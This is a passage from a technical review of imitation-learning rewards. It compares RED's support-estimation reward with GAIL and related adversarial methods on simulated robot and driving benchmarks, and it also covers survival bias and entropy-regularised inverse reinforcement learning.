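| Reacher | −3.7 | −8.8 | −9.1 | −9.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 4159.8 | 1892.0 | −0.2 | 4604.7 |
| Walker2d | 5505.8 | 248.2 | 2372.8 | 5295.4 |
| Ant | 4821.0 | 1752.0 | 1005.5 | 1013.3 |
| Humanoid | 10413.1 | 539.4 | 6012.0 | 8781.2 |

On Hopper, RED matched GAIL when both had full trajectories, but without them it scored little more than a quarter as much as GAIL. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it did worse than behavioral cloning.

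RED's scores on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant are close to what a motionless robot would get. Hopper and Ant give 1 point per step for staying upright, or 1,000 over a full episode, and HalfCheetah has no such bonus. Wang and colleagues don't describe how the robots moved, but a support estimate that was too loose would produce scores like these.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a Hopper without demonstrations, using an untrained classifier that gave every state-action pair the same positive reward. It scored about 1,000, which also suggests that RED's reward on thinned data may have contributed little on Hopper beyond being positive.

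Thinning may not explain the whole drop on HalfCheetah and Ant. In their first paper, Wang and colleagues had to start RED from a cloned policy on these two tasks, and the follow-up doesn't mention doing so.

On Humanoid, RED learned a poor gait but never fell in 50 test runs. The task gives 5 points per step for staying upright, which could account for about 5,000 of the 6,012 points. RED also had 20 times as many demonstrated pairs on Humanoid as on the other tasks.

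### Multiplying the two rewards

GAIL coped with 200 pairs in most of these tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its changing reward, which steers the learner away from pairs it overuses. A GAIL learner that stands still therefore soon finds that standing still no longer pays. But GAIL's classifier can be unreliable where expert data are sparse. Wang and colleagues wanted the support estimate to cover for that weakness, so they multiplied the two signals:

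$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{RED}}(s,a)\,\bigl(1 - D(s,a)\bigr).$$

As before, $D$ is high on pairs that look like the learner's. The usual GAIL reward, $-\log D$, has no upper limit and could outweigh the support score. The bounded reward, $1-D$, lies between 0 and 1, as the support score does, so neither dominates. Wang and colleagues call the combined method SAIL-b when it uses the bounded reward and SAIL when it uses the logarithm. GAIL-b is GAIL with the bounded reward and no support score.

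Some made-up values show why they chose a product instead of a sum.

| Pair | Support score | $1-D$ | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated step | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.45 |
| Far from the support, classifier mistaken | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Standing still, overused by the learner | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| Correct step between demonstrated ones | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

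The product gives a bad pair a low reward whenever either signal is low. The sum still gives the pair in the second row over half the reward of the best alternative, the demonstrated step, and the pair in the third row almost half. Wang and colleagues report that the sum did noticeably worse in preliminary experiments, though they give no figures.

The last row shows that when the support estimate is too tight, the product gives correct behaviour almost no reward, whatever the classifier outputs. A low $\sigma$ is therefore more attractive here than in RED alone. With $\sigma = 1$ in the walking example, the most distant correct step has a support score of 0.78, and the classifier can penalise the robot that stands still.

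### What the two propositions prove

Wang and colleagues justify multiplying the RED score by the adversarial reward with two short results. One assumes that, for state-action pairs outside the expert's support, the RED score falls towards zero at the rate $n^{-\alpha_{\text{RED}}}$ and the adversarial reward at $n^{-\alpha_{\text{GAIL}}}$. Since neither factor can exceed 1, the product is no larger than the smaller factor, so it falls at least as fast as the faster of the two. If the bounds at some $n$ are 0.20 for RED and 0.05 for GAIL, the bound for the product is 0.05, while for a sum it would be 0.25.

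The other result concerns state-action pairs on the expert's support. If the RED score for these pairs approaches 1 at the rate $n^{-\alpha_{\text{RED}}}$, its product with the adversarial reward approaches the adversarial reward at the same rate. With enough data, the support score therefore barely changes GAIL's reward on these pairs. If the expert's support covers all state-action pairs, the method becomes GAIL-b.

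Wang and colleagues conclude that the combined method needs no more expert data than GAIL, which is more than the propositions prove. The propositions compare how quickly the rewards identify the support, not how good the resulting policies are, and nobody had established a rate for GAIL. With few demonstrations, the bound for pairs on the support can also be too weak to rule out the veto in the last row of the table.

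RED's graded reward doesn't satisfy the assumption about pairs off the support, at least if $\sigma$ is fixed. In the earlier kernel example with a single supported pair, the squared residual at a distance of 0.1 is 0.18. With $\sigma = 10$, the reward there is $e^{-1.8}$, or about 0.17, and more data won't reduce it. To make it fall to zero, the user would have to raise $\sigma$ as the data grow. But $\sigma$ must rise more slowly than the error on the support shrinks, or the reward on the support won't approach 1.

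### Results of the combined reward

The experiments used the same thinned data as before.

| Task | GAIL | GAIL-b | SAIL | SAIL-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3826.5 | 3810.5 | 3824.7 | 3811.6 |
| Reacher | −9.1 | −8.3 | −7.5 | −7.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4604.7 | 4510.0 | 4747.5 | 4632.2 |
| Walker2d | 5295.4 | 5388.1 | 5293.0 | 5438.6 |
| Ant | 1013.3 | 3413.1 | 3330.4 | 4176.3 |
| Humanoid | 8781.2 | 10132.5 | 9292.8 | 10589.6 |

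Multiplying the reward by RED's score did not visibly hurt performance on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where RED alone had failed. The gains were largest on Ant and Humanoid, but much of the improvement over GAIL came from bounding the reward. On Ant, the bound alone added 2,400 points, and RED's score added another 763.

The support score's clearest benefit was consistency. On Humanoid, the standard deviation over 50 test runs was 1,859 for GAIL-b and 52 for SAIL-b. GAIL-b walked well in most runs but occasionally fell, while SAIL-b did not fall.

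These figures describe the best policy from five random seeds for each method, so they don't measure how often a method works. If training succeeded with only 30% of seeds, the best of five would still succeed 83% of the time. GAIL, for example, converged to poor policies with two of its five seeds on Humanoid. Picking the best seed also requires the true reward.

The training curves are better evidence because they average over all five seeds. In those curves, SAIL-b learned faster and more steadily on Reacher, Ant and Humanoid, and did about as well as the alternatives on the other three tasks.

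### The incentive to keep an episode going

A reward that is never negative encourages the learner to prolong an episode, since extra steps can never lower its total reward. RED's reward and both of the adversarial rewards above have this survival bias.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states and a goal. The expert moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner could instead go back from $s_2$ to $s_1$ once before finishing. Even with an ideal classifier and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward $-\log D$ gives the detour a total of 2.44 and the expert's route 1.78.

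An exact support reward does worse. The expert's route earns $1 + 0.99 = 1.99$. A learner that goes back and forth forever earns 1 on every other step, for a total of

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.3.$$

This expert is deterministic, so a learner that never left the expert's support would copy it exactly. But the learner with the highest total reward leaves the support on every second step. The earlier guarantees for deterministic experts should therefore be applied carefully when finishing a task stops the reward.

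Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by treating the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which the learner enters and never leaves, and letting the classifier learn a reward for it. The same idea fixes the support reward. If the absorbing state counts as part of the expert's support, finishing directly earns 1 at every step forever, or 100 in total, compared with 50.3 for the endless loop.

More demonstrations don't remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues used 600 human demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to reach or push a block quickly. With a positive reward and no absorbing states, the arm failed completely, but with absorbing states it soon learned both tasks.

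Making every reward negative creates the opposite problem, where the learner ends episodes early, as happened with Ford and colleagues' CartPole agents. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias and recommends rewards that can take either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues found that such rewards don't always prevent it. Early in training the classifier easily recognises the learner, so most rewards are negative, and the learner may end its episodes early instead of imitating.

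### Landing with and without early termination

Wang and colleagues tested survival bias on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land between two flags. A human gave 10 demonstrations. In the default version, an episode ends when the craft crashes, flies out of view or lands. Ending the episode after a crash already helps a learner with positive rewards, because it gets no more reward once it crashes.

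Wang and colleagues also built a version in which only a successful landing ends the episode, and another in which every episode runs to the time limit. The table gives average true rewards over 50 runs.

| Method | Default | Only landing ends it | Only the time limit ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 253.6 | not given | 253.6 |
| Cloning | 100.4 | not tested | 100.4 |
| RED | 13.8 | not tested | −39.3 |
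| GAIL | 258.3 | −7.2 | 169.7 or −69.3 |
| GAIL-b | 250.5 | 4.2 | −69.3 or 169.7 |
| SAIL | 257.0 | 261.1 | 238.0 |
| SAIL-b | 263.0 | 252.1 | 256.8 |
| GAIL with absorbing states | 271.5 | 110.2 | not applicable |
| GAIL-b with absorbing states | 270.0 | 186.0 | not applicable |

Two entries are uncertain. For the version with only a time limit, the paper's main table lists 169.7 for GAIL and −69.3 for GAIL-b, but its appendix swaps the two scores. Both are well below the scores of SAIL and SAIL-b, so the comparison with the combined method holds either way.

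The middle column is the most direct test of survival bias, because landing there cuts off all further reward. GAIL and GAIL-b scored close to zero, and adding absorbing states recovered only part of the loss. SAIL and SAIL-b matched the human expert's default score without absorbing states. In the last column no learner can prolong an episode, so that test mainly measures whether the reward is higher for resting on the ground than for hovering. Wang and colleagues found that SAIL-b's reward favoured switching off the engines after touchdown much more strongly than GAIL's or RED's.

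The combined reward is still never negative, so it can't remove the bias entirely. Suppose landing gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while hovering gives $h$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, hovering forever has a discounted return of $100h$, so landing has a higher return only if $h$ is below 0.01. Wang and colleagues saw all the adversarial methods, including their own, switch between hovering and landing during training, and they describe their solution as partial.

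### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A reward near zero can be a problem even when demonstrations are plentiful and cover the expert's behaviour well. Li, Huang and Su (2025) used 100 to 500 trajectories per task in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*. They explain that if the starting policy is far from the expert, a RED-style reward is close to zero for almost everything the learner tries, so learning is slow or fails.

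Blondé and colleagues tested a version of RED with 1, 4 and 11 trajectories, again keeping one step in 20, so a single trajectory gave only 50 pairs. They conclude that RED fails to capture the expert's distribution in practice, and their own adversarial method did better. They attribute RED's failure to learning its reward before the learner has taken a step, and from only examples of good behaviour. Their version used the percentile rescaling instead of a tuned $\sigma$, so a tuned RED might have done better.

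Their cloning results suggest that performance depends on the gaps within recordings as well as the number of recordings. With 11 full trajectories, about 11,000 pairs, cloning did very well on Humanoid. Blondé and colleagues also ran three tasks with more varied starting states, where a few recordings leave more situations uncovered. Several existing methods were erratic on these tasks or never came close to the expert.

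Better results with a single demonstration come from methods that rely less on the support reward to guide exploration. DRIL's best policies beat behavioral cloning with one trajectory in CarRacing, but their training started from a policy trained by behavioral cloning. ReLOAD, the method in *From Novelty to Imitation*, learns from previously logged data instead of by trial and error.

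## How do support rewards compare with adversarial training?

Mistakes in a support reward are permanent, whereas an adversarial reward decreases for any behaviour the learner overuses. However, the adversarial reward keeps changing while the learner tries to maximise it, which is a disadvantage.

Neither support rewards nor adversarial training has consistently done better in experiments. RED did about as well as GAIL in its first tests in 2019, but a 2025 study found it weaker than an adversarial method built from the same networks. A comparison that gave every method the same tuning budget found little difference in performance between RED, DRIL and GAIL.

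### How GAIL's reward changes during training

GAIL repeatedly updates its classifier on the expert's pairs and fresh samples of the learner's behaviour, then updates the policy to earn more reward from the new classifier. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, improving either the policy or the classifier makes the other's task harder.

Ho and Ermon treat $\log D$ as a cost, so the reward is $-\log D$. With the ideal classifier $D^* = \rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$, this becomes

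$$-\log D^*(s,a) = \log\left(1+\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\right).$$

The reward is high for pairs that the expert visits much more often than the learner does. As the learner visits such a pair more often, $\rho_\pi$ rises and the reward falls. A pair that only the learner visits has a reward of $\log 1 = 0$.

The table gives the ideal reward in the example with one state and four actions, where the expert picks A, B and C with frequencies 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

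| Learner's frequencies for A, B, C, D | Reward for A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.53 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.66 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

A learner that picks all four actions equally often gets the most reward for A, which it underuses most. By the second row it has gone too far, and B now has the highest reward because the learner takes it only a ninth as often as the expert. In the last row the frequencies match, and A, B and C all earn $\log 2$, or about 0.69. (The learner no longer tries D, but would earn almost nothing if it started to do so occasionally.)

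The last row is the ideal support reward multiplied by 0.69. GAIL and support estimation therefore end with the same reward, up to scale, but only GAIL's reward changes if the learner then departs from the expert's distribution. If the learner began to overuse C, GAIL's reward for C would drop, while the support reward would stay at 1.

A new learner therefore can't learn the expert's frequencies from the final GAIL classifier. Once frozen, that classifier is a support reward, and a learner could maximise it by always picking C. Arulkumaran and Lillrank describe a variant, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which builds the policy's own action probabilities into the classifier so that a more informative reward can remain after training.

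The policy also has to change slowly. A learner that fully maximised the reward in the first row would always choose A. The next ideal classifier would give A a reward of 0.64 and place no upper limit on the rewards for B and C, so the learner would then switch away from A. Ho and Ermon take one gradient step on the classifier and then a policy step of limited size. They say they limit the policy step because the gradient is noisy, but the limit also helps prevent these sudden switches.

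### Overfitting and forgetting

The formula assumes an ideal classifier, one that is optimal for the two true distributions. A real classifier is trained on only a limited number of expert pairs, and a flexible network can memorise them. With continuous states, even a perfect learner almost never reproduces a recorded pair exactly, so the classifier can still distinguish the learner's pairs from the expert's. It then gives the learner's correct actions almost no reward. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting in their two-action task and in a driving task.

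They also saw forgetting in the driving task, where the learner would avoid an obstacle, then lose that ability after the classifier changed the reward. One plausible cause is that once the learner stops crashing, the classifier no longer gets examples of crashes, so nothing keeps its output low for them.

Keeping old samples in the classifier's training data can help, but the classifier then compares the expert with a mixture of past and current learners. Suppose half the stored samples come from an earlier learner that always picked A, and half come from the current learner, which already matches the expert. The stored frequencies of A, B and C are then 0.95, 0.045 and 0.005. The ideal reward is 0.67 for A and 1.10 for B and C. Until the old samples are gone, this reward pushes the learner to pick B and C more often than the expert does.

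A separate problem arises when the learner and the expert have no state-action pairs in common. The ideal classifier then outputs 1 for every pair the learner produces, so every reward is zero, which is as uninformative as a 0-or-1 support reward. In practice, GAIL relies on an imperfect classifier whose output changes gradually between nearby pairs, much as RED relies on a prediction error that rises gradually away from the demonstrations.

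Researchers often train the classifier with a gradient penalty, which penalizes it when small changes in its input cause large changes in its output. Blondé and colleagues report that every adversarial method they compared with their own needed this penalty, and that it roughly doubles the computation needed for the network's gradients.

ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson introduced in 2019, rewrites a divergence between the two occupancy measures in terms of a function similar to a long-term value. It trains the policy directly against that function, so it needs no separate reward. It can work from the demonstrations without fresh samples of the learner's behaviour, but it still trains two networks against each other.

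### RED's first results on simulated robots

In 2019, Wang and colleagues compared RED and their autoencoder variant with GAIL and the moment-matching method GMMIL on five simulated robots. Each task had four expert trajectories. The table gives average true rewards over 50 test runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | GAIL | GMMIL | Autoencoder | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3614 (7) | 3309 (26) | 3478 (3) | 3626 (4) |
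| HalfCheetah | 4516 (549) | 3464 (476) | 3381 (102) | 3072 (85) |
| Reacher | −32.4 (39.8) | −11.9 (5.3) | −10.9 (5.6) | −10.4 (5.2) |
| Walker2d | 4878 (2848) | 2967 (702) | 4098 (118) | 4481 (21) |
| Ant | 3187 (904) | no success | 3779 (423) | 3553 (349) |

RED matched or beat GAIL on every task except HalfCheetah, where it scored about a third lower. On Walker2d its average was 8% lower, but GAIL's scores varied so much that 50 runs are too few to establish a difference of that size. RED's scores varied far less, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its fixed reward.

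The comparison with GAIL is weaker than it looks. All five GAIL averages, and their standard deviations, are identical to those that Ho and Ermon published in 2016, so Wang and colleagues apparently copied them. This matters in three ways:

- **Demonstrations.** Ho and Ermon's trajectories had about 50 state-action pairs each, which gives GAIL about 200 pairs per task. RED probably had full trajectories and so far more pairs, since its Hopper score fell sharply when Wang and colleagues thinned the data to 200 pairs in their follow-up. RED's tie with GAIL on Hopper was therefore probably not on equal data.
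- **Practice.** GAIL had 25 million steps of practice on most of these tasks, while Wang and colleagues stopped all their training within 5 million.
- **Spread.** GAIL's Reacher figures cover seven separately trained policies. A standard deviation over test runs of a single policy measures how consistently that policy behaves, but not how reliably training produces a good one.

RED also had to start from a cloned policy on HalfCheetah and Ant, whereas GAIL started from a random one. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards that change during training, as GAIL's do, may encourage exploration. The formula above supports this, because the reward for any behaviour falls as the learner repeats it, which makes other expert-like behaviour relatively more rewarding. But adversarial methods can also benefit from a cloned start. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as training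 the experts on the true reward, and Ho and Ermon expected a cloned start to speed it up.

### One demonstration from a human driver

Wang and colleagues' largest gains came in a driving simulator. A person drove once along a straight track at about 100 km/h, avoiding obstacles placed at random in its three lanes. The recording sampled the driver's actions 20 times a second. The learner received 24 numbers describing distances to nearby objects, the car's position and direction relative to the track, and its speed. It had to infer from this one recording that obstacles were dangerous and where the track ended.

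Every method started from a cloned policy and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the distance driven without a collision over five runs on the same track.

| Method | Average | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1033 | 474 | 1956 |
| GAIL | 795 | 395 | 1576 |
| GMMIL | 2024 | 981 | 3624 |
| Autoencoder | 4378 | 1726 | 7485 |
| RED | 4825 | 1552 | 7485 |
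| Human expert | 7485 | 0 | 7485 |

RED drove six times as far as GAIL on average and finished the track in its best run. GAIL did slightly worse than the cloned policies. Wang and colleagues found that RED and the autoencoder gave almost no reward in states close to a collision, although the recording contained no collisions. GMMIL sometimes gave a positive reward just before a collision.

However, only RED and the autoencoder received the extra penalty for ending an episode far from the demonstrations, which in this task amounts to a penalty for crashing. Wang and colleagues didn't test RED without the penalty or GAIL with it, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the support reward. RED was also less consistent here than on the robots, with a standard deviation of about a third of its average.

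### A comparison with equal tuning

Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. Arulkumaran and Lillrank tried to avoid this by running seven imitation methods from one codebase and giving each the same tuning budget. Three were adversarial, namely GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL (a variant of AIRL that minimises a different divergence).

The experiments used four simulated robots and public datasets of one million steps, recorded from a reinforcement learning agent during training. Keeping every 20th step left about 50,000 pairs per task. All methods except cloning used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

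Tuning used 20 trials per method on each task and scored them by the true reward, which someone with only demonstrations wouldn't have. The table gives the results of the 2023 version, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the true reward | 936 | 1299 | 1114 | 536 |
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1078 | 1107 |
| Cloning | 629 | 509 | 1006 | 220 |
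| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1411 | 497 | 519 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1193 | 645 |
| RED | 403 | −1374 | 641 | 548 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1416 | 762 | 591 |

GMMIL did best on Hopper and Walker2D, and second best after cloning on Ant and HalfCheetah. RED and DRIL beat GAIL on Hopper and Walker2D, scored about the same on Ant, and failed even more badly on HalfCheetah. The differences between RED and DRIL were smaller than the typical spread between training runs.

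On Walker2D, PPO with the true reward (first row) scored only 536, slightly below both RED and DRIL. PPO probably limited every method's score there, so the task is weak evidence about which reward is best. On HalfCheetah, PPO reached 1,299 with the true reward, so it could solve the task, and RED and DRIL probably failed because of their rewards. Arulkumaran and Lillrank write that PPO did significantly worse than the demonstrations, but in their table this is true only on Walker2D.

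They also changed several methods. They removed the cloning updates that DRIL depends on and used dropout instead of separate clones. Cloning scored 509 on HalfCheetah, which suggests that the missing updates would have helped there. For RED, they calculated $\sigma$ from a median over the expert data because they found Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing it unclear. They added a gradient penalty to GAIL and used AIRL's reward, which is $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$ for an ideal classifier. This reward is zero where the expert's and learner's frequencies match and negative where the learner's is higher.

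Giving each method the same 20 attempts to find good settings may have put GAIL at a disadvantage, because adversarial methods have more settings to search. The best settings showed no clear pattern across the tasks, so a user couldn't simply copy them to a new task.

### Why moment matching won

GMMIL's reward for a pair $x$ is its average similarity to the $M$ expert pairs, minus its average similarity to $N$ pairs from the learner:

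$$r(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} k(x,x_i^*) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x,x_j).$$

In the four-action example, if similarity is 1 for the same action and 0 for different ones, GMMIL's reward for each action is the expert's frequency minus the learner's. If the learner always picks C, the reward is $0.90$ for A and $-0.99$ for C. GMMIL's reward therefore moves in the same direction as GAIL's, but without a classifier that can overfit.

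Arulkumaran and Lillrank let the tuning process remove the second term of GMMIL's reward, and it did so on two of the four robots. On those two, GMMIL, the winning method, used a fixed reward that measured only the average similarity to the expert's pairs and didn't depend on the learner.

Unlike a support reward, this fixed reward is higher for pairs the expert visits often. In the example, it would give A 0.90, B 0.09 and C 0.01. A learner would maximise it by always choosing A. This doesn't match the expert's frequencies, but it avoids the rare actions that a support reward permits.

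GMMIL's success is surprising after its poor results in 2019, when Wang and colleagues couldn't get it to work on Ant. The amount of data may explain the change, because GMMIL's averages are noisy when samples are small but should be much less noisy with about 50,000 expert pairs. So much data also favours cloning, which makes this comparison a poor guide to how the methods perform with few demonstrations, the setting RED and DRIL were meant for.

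### Adding the learner's behaviour to RED

Blondé and colleagues come closest to testing what a changing reward adds. Their method, noise-guided transport, trains a predictor on the expert's pairs as RED does, but the predictor also learns to make its error $h$ large on the learner's pairs, by minimising

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{expert}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{learner}}[h(x)].$$

The reward is $\exp(-h)$ before rescaling, where $h$ is the error. If the learner overuses a state-action pair, the second term raises the error there, which lowers the reward. Blondé and colleagues kept only the first term to get a version of RED for comparison. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

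Blondé and colleagues ran noise-guided transport and RED on five simulated robots, with four training runs per setting and thinned demonstrations. Noise-guided transport reached expert performance throughout, and RED fell short. Since the two methods differ mainly in the second term, this is good evidence that information about the learner helps when demonstrations are scarce. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers designed the shared networks for noise-guided transport and gave that method a different error function on the hardest robot, the humanoid.

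The second term also makes training more fragile. The predictor can always lower $L$ by increasing its errors on the learner's pairs, and without a constraint these errors can grow indefinitely. Blondé and colleagues limit this growth with spectral normalisation, which restricts how much each layer can stretch its input. When they removed it, training collapsed completely. Changing how the weights were initialised also made training unstable. RED has no second term, so nothing in its training pushes errors upwards.

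With a limit on how steeply $h$ can change, $L$ measures the earth mover's distance between expert and learner. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If the expert always steers 3.2 degrees, the distance is 1.8 for a learner that always steers 5 degrees and 6.8 for one that always steers 10. GAIL's Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for both learners, because neither overlaps with the expert.

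A better distance isn't enough by itself. Blondé and colleagues also tested a more standard method based on the earth mover's distance, and it did worse than their own method. They conclude that the distance is hard to estimate well.

### Adversarial imitation in 2025 and 2026

GAIL remains a common starting point. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) replaces GAIL's classifier with one based on flow matching, a technique from generative modelling. Its baselines include GAIL, AIRL and a version that uses the earth mover's distance, all of which date from 2019 or earlier.

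Instability is still a concern. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, traces part of it to how GAIL calculates its reward. The ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ has no upper limit, so a pair that the learner rarely visits can earn a very large reward. One remedy in the survey is to cap the reward. In the four-action example, a cap of 1 would reduce the reward for B in the second row of the first table from 2.30 to 1, and B would still be the best choice.

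The survey also lists as a key limitation that GAIL cannot handle demonstrations with several distinct ways of acting. In theory GAIL should copy all of them, because its objective reaches its minimum only when the distributions match. But a learner can only learn from the rewards it receives, so a high reward for C has little effect if the learner never tries C. Missing C also raises the objective only slightly, because a learner that picks A and B in the expert's proportions is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the expert.

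Researchers now also use adversarial training with large robot policies. *TAD* (2026) trains a policy to imitate a teacher vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The classifier's only input is the robot's joint positions at a single moment, so it doesn't need a record of the teacher's actions.

Adversarial training matches only the distribution of the classifier's inputs. *TAD* compares how often the teacher and the learner adopt each pose, but not the order of the poses. Opening a drawer and closing it might take an arm through the same poses in opposite orders, and this classifier couldn't tell the two movements apart. Support rewards computed from single poses have the same limitation, because an RND predictor trained on one movement would also have low error on the other.

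### Computation and tuning

A fixed reward saves the time spent updating a classifier. Arulkumaran and Lillrank timed one million training steps on Hopper under standardised settings and measured memory separately.

| Method | Preparation (seconds) | Training (seconds) | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 18 | none | 435 |
| GAIL | none | 2,653 | 569 |
| GMMIL | none | 3,524 | 14,539 |
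| RED | 21 | 2,021 | 1,041 |
| DRIL | 30 | 1,982 | 604 |

RED and DRIL took about a quarter less time than GAIL, although RED used almost twice as much memory. GMMIL used much more memory because it compares every new state-action pair with every expert pair. Ciosek's fixed reward saved even more time, but the GAIL baseline in that comparison trained its classifier very heavily.

Support rewards don't always run faster than adversarial methods. In Blondé and colleagues' tests, their version of RED ran at about the same speed as noise-guided transport, which completed 712 steps per second on the humanoid, while standard adversarial methods completed between 741 and 763. Their RED apparently kept training its predictor while the agent practiced, so it didn't save the time that finishing the reward first can save.

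Tuning is harder to compare because the two methods have different kinds of settings. RED depends heavily on $\sigma$, but its reward is fixed, so a user can check it before the learner starts training. GAIL's classifier has a learning rate, a number of updates per round, a penalty strength and a store of old samples, and a user can see their effects only as the learner changes.

A reward that passes such checks can still be too close to zero early in training to guide exploration. Li and colleagues estimate both the expert's and the learner's distributions, partly to encourage exploration then.

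### What the benchmarks leave untested

Most of these experiments use simulated robots and experts trained by reinforcement learning on one reward. Such an expert usually has a single gait and varies it only slightly. If it were fully deterministic, staying on its support and matching its frequencies would be the same aim. Differences in the reported results therefore mostly reflect how well each method estimates and optimises its reward, and are weak evidence on whether matching frequencies is the better aim.

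Arulkumaran and Lillrank's data may be more varied because it came from an agent during training. But they tested each policy with its randomness switched off, so their results don't show how often it would have chosen each action.

All the comparisons also grade policies by true reward. On Hopper, GMMIL scored 1,193 against 1,078 for the demonstrations. It may have copied the demonstrator closely without its mistakes, or it may have found a different gait, and the score is consistent with either. A test of frequency matching would need an expert that deliberately uses several gaits or routes, and a measure of how often the learner uses each one.

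Human demonstrations could change the rankings again. Wang and colleagues' driving task used a human expert, but only a single recording, which shows almost nothing about how that person's choices vary. Orsini and colleagues found that in adversarial imitation, human data can differ so much from data produced by trained agents that a different form of reward works best. Arulkumaran and Lillrank cite this finding and suggest testing the other methods, including RED and DRIL, on human data too.

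## What must be added to a support reward to match frequencies?

A support reward doesn't encode how often the expert takes each action. To match the expert's frequencies, the objective must include that information and a term that depends on the learner's own behaviour. That term can be a bonus for choosing actions at random, or a penalty that grows as the learner visits the same state-action pairs more often.

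### Why a fixed reward is never enough

In the example with one state and four actions, no fixed reward could make the expert's mix the only best policy. The same holds for any expert that randomises, in any task with finitely many states and actions.

A policy's total reward is an average over its occupancy measure. *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to set up its method. Total reward is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, so if one occupancy measure is a weighted average of two others, its total reward is the same weighted average of theirs. A randomised policy's occupancy measure is always a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

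In the delivery robot example, the expert waits or delivers with probability 0.5 each at every step, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The table gives the share of discounted time that three policies spend on each activity.

| Policy | Waiting | Delivering | After delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Wait forever | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The expert | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 |

The expert's row is 10/11 of the first row plus 1/11 of the second. Under any fixed reward, the expert's total is the same weighted average of the two deterministic policies' totals, so at least one of those policies does at least as well as the expert. If the two tie, every probability of waiting is equally good. A better estimate of the reward therefore can't make the expert's probability of waiting the only optimal one.

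### A bonus for randomness

One way out is to reward the learner for randomising. The entropy of a policy in a state $s$ is

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s).$$

The entropy $H(\pi(\cdot|s))$ is 0 if the learner always takes the same action in state $s$ and highest if it takes all actions equally often. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the learner maximises the discounted sum of $r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. In each state it then maximises a linear function of its action probabilities plus an entropy term, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) sets out. Because the entropy term is strictly concave, only one choice of action probabilities is best, even when several actions would otherwise be tied.

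Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting policy. For a fixed reward it is unique, and it has the form

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q^*(s,a')/\lambda)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$ plus the most the learner can earn afterwards, including future bonuses.

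The reward that makes the expert's policy optimal is $\log \pi_E(a|s)$, with $\lambda = 1$. In any state, the learner's average reward plus its bonus is then

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi_E(a|s) - \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s) = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence on the right is zero when the two policies agree in that state and positive otherwise. The expert therefore receives a reward of 0 at every step, and any policy that differs from the expert's in a state it visits receives a lower total reward. The table shows this for the four-action example.

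| Policy | Average reward | Entropy bonus | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own mix | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Always A | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |
| A, B and C equally often | −2.37 | 1.10 | −1.27 |
| Always C | −4.61 | 0 | −4.61 |

Belomestny and colleagues also characterise every other reward that works. For a bonus of size $\lambda$, these are the rewards

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi_E(a|s) + f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')\,|\,s,a],$$

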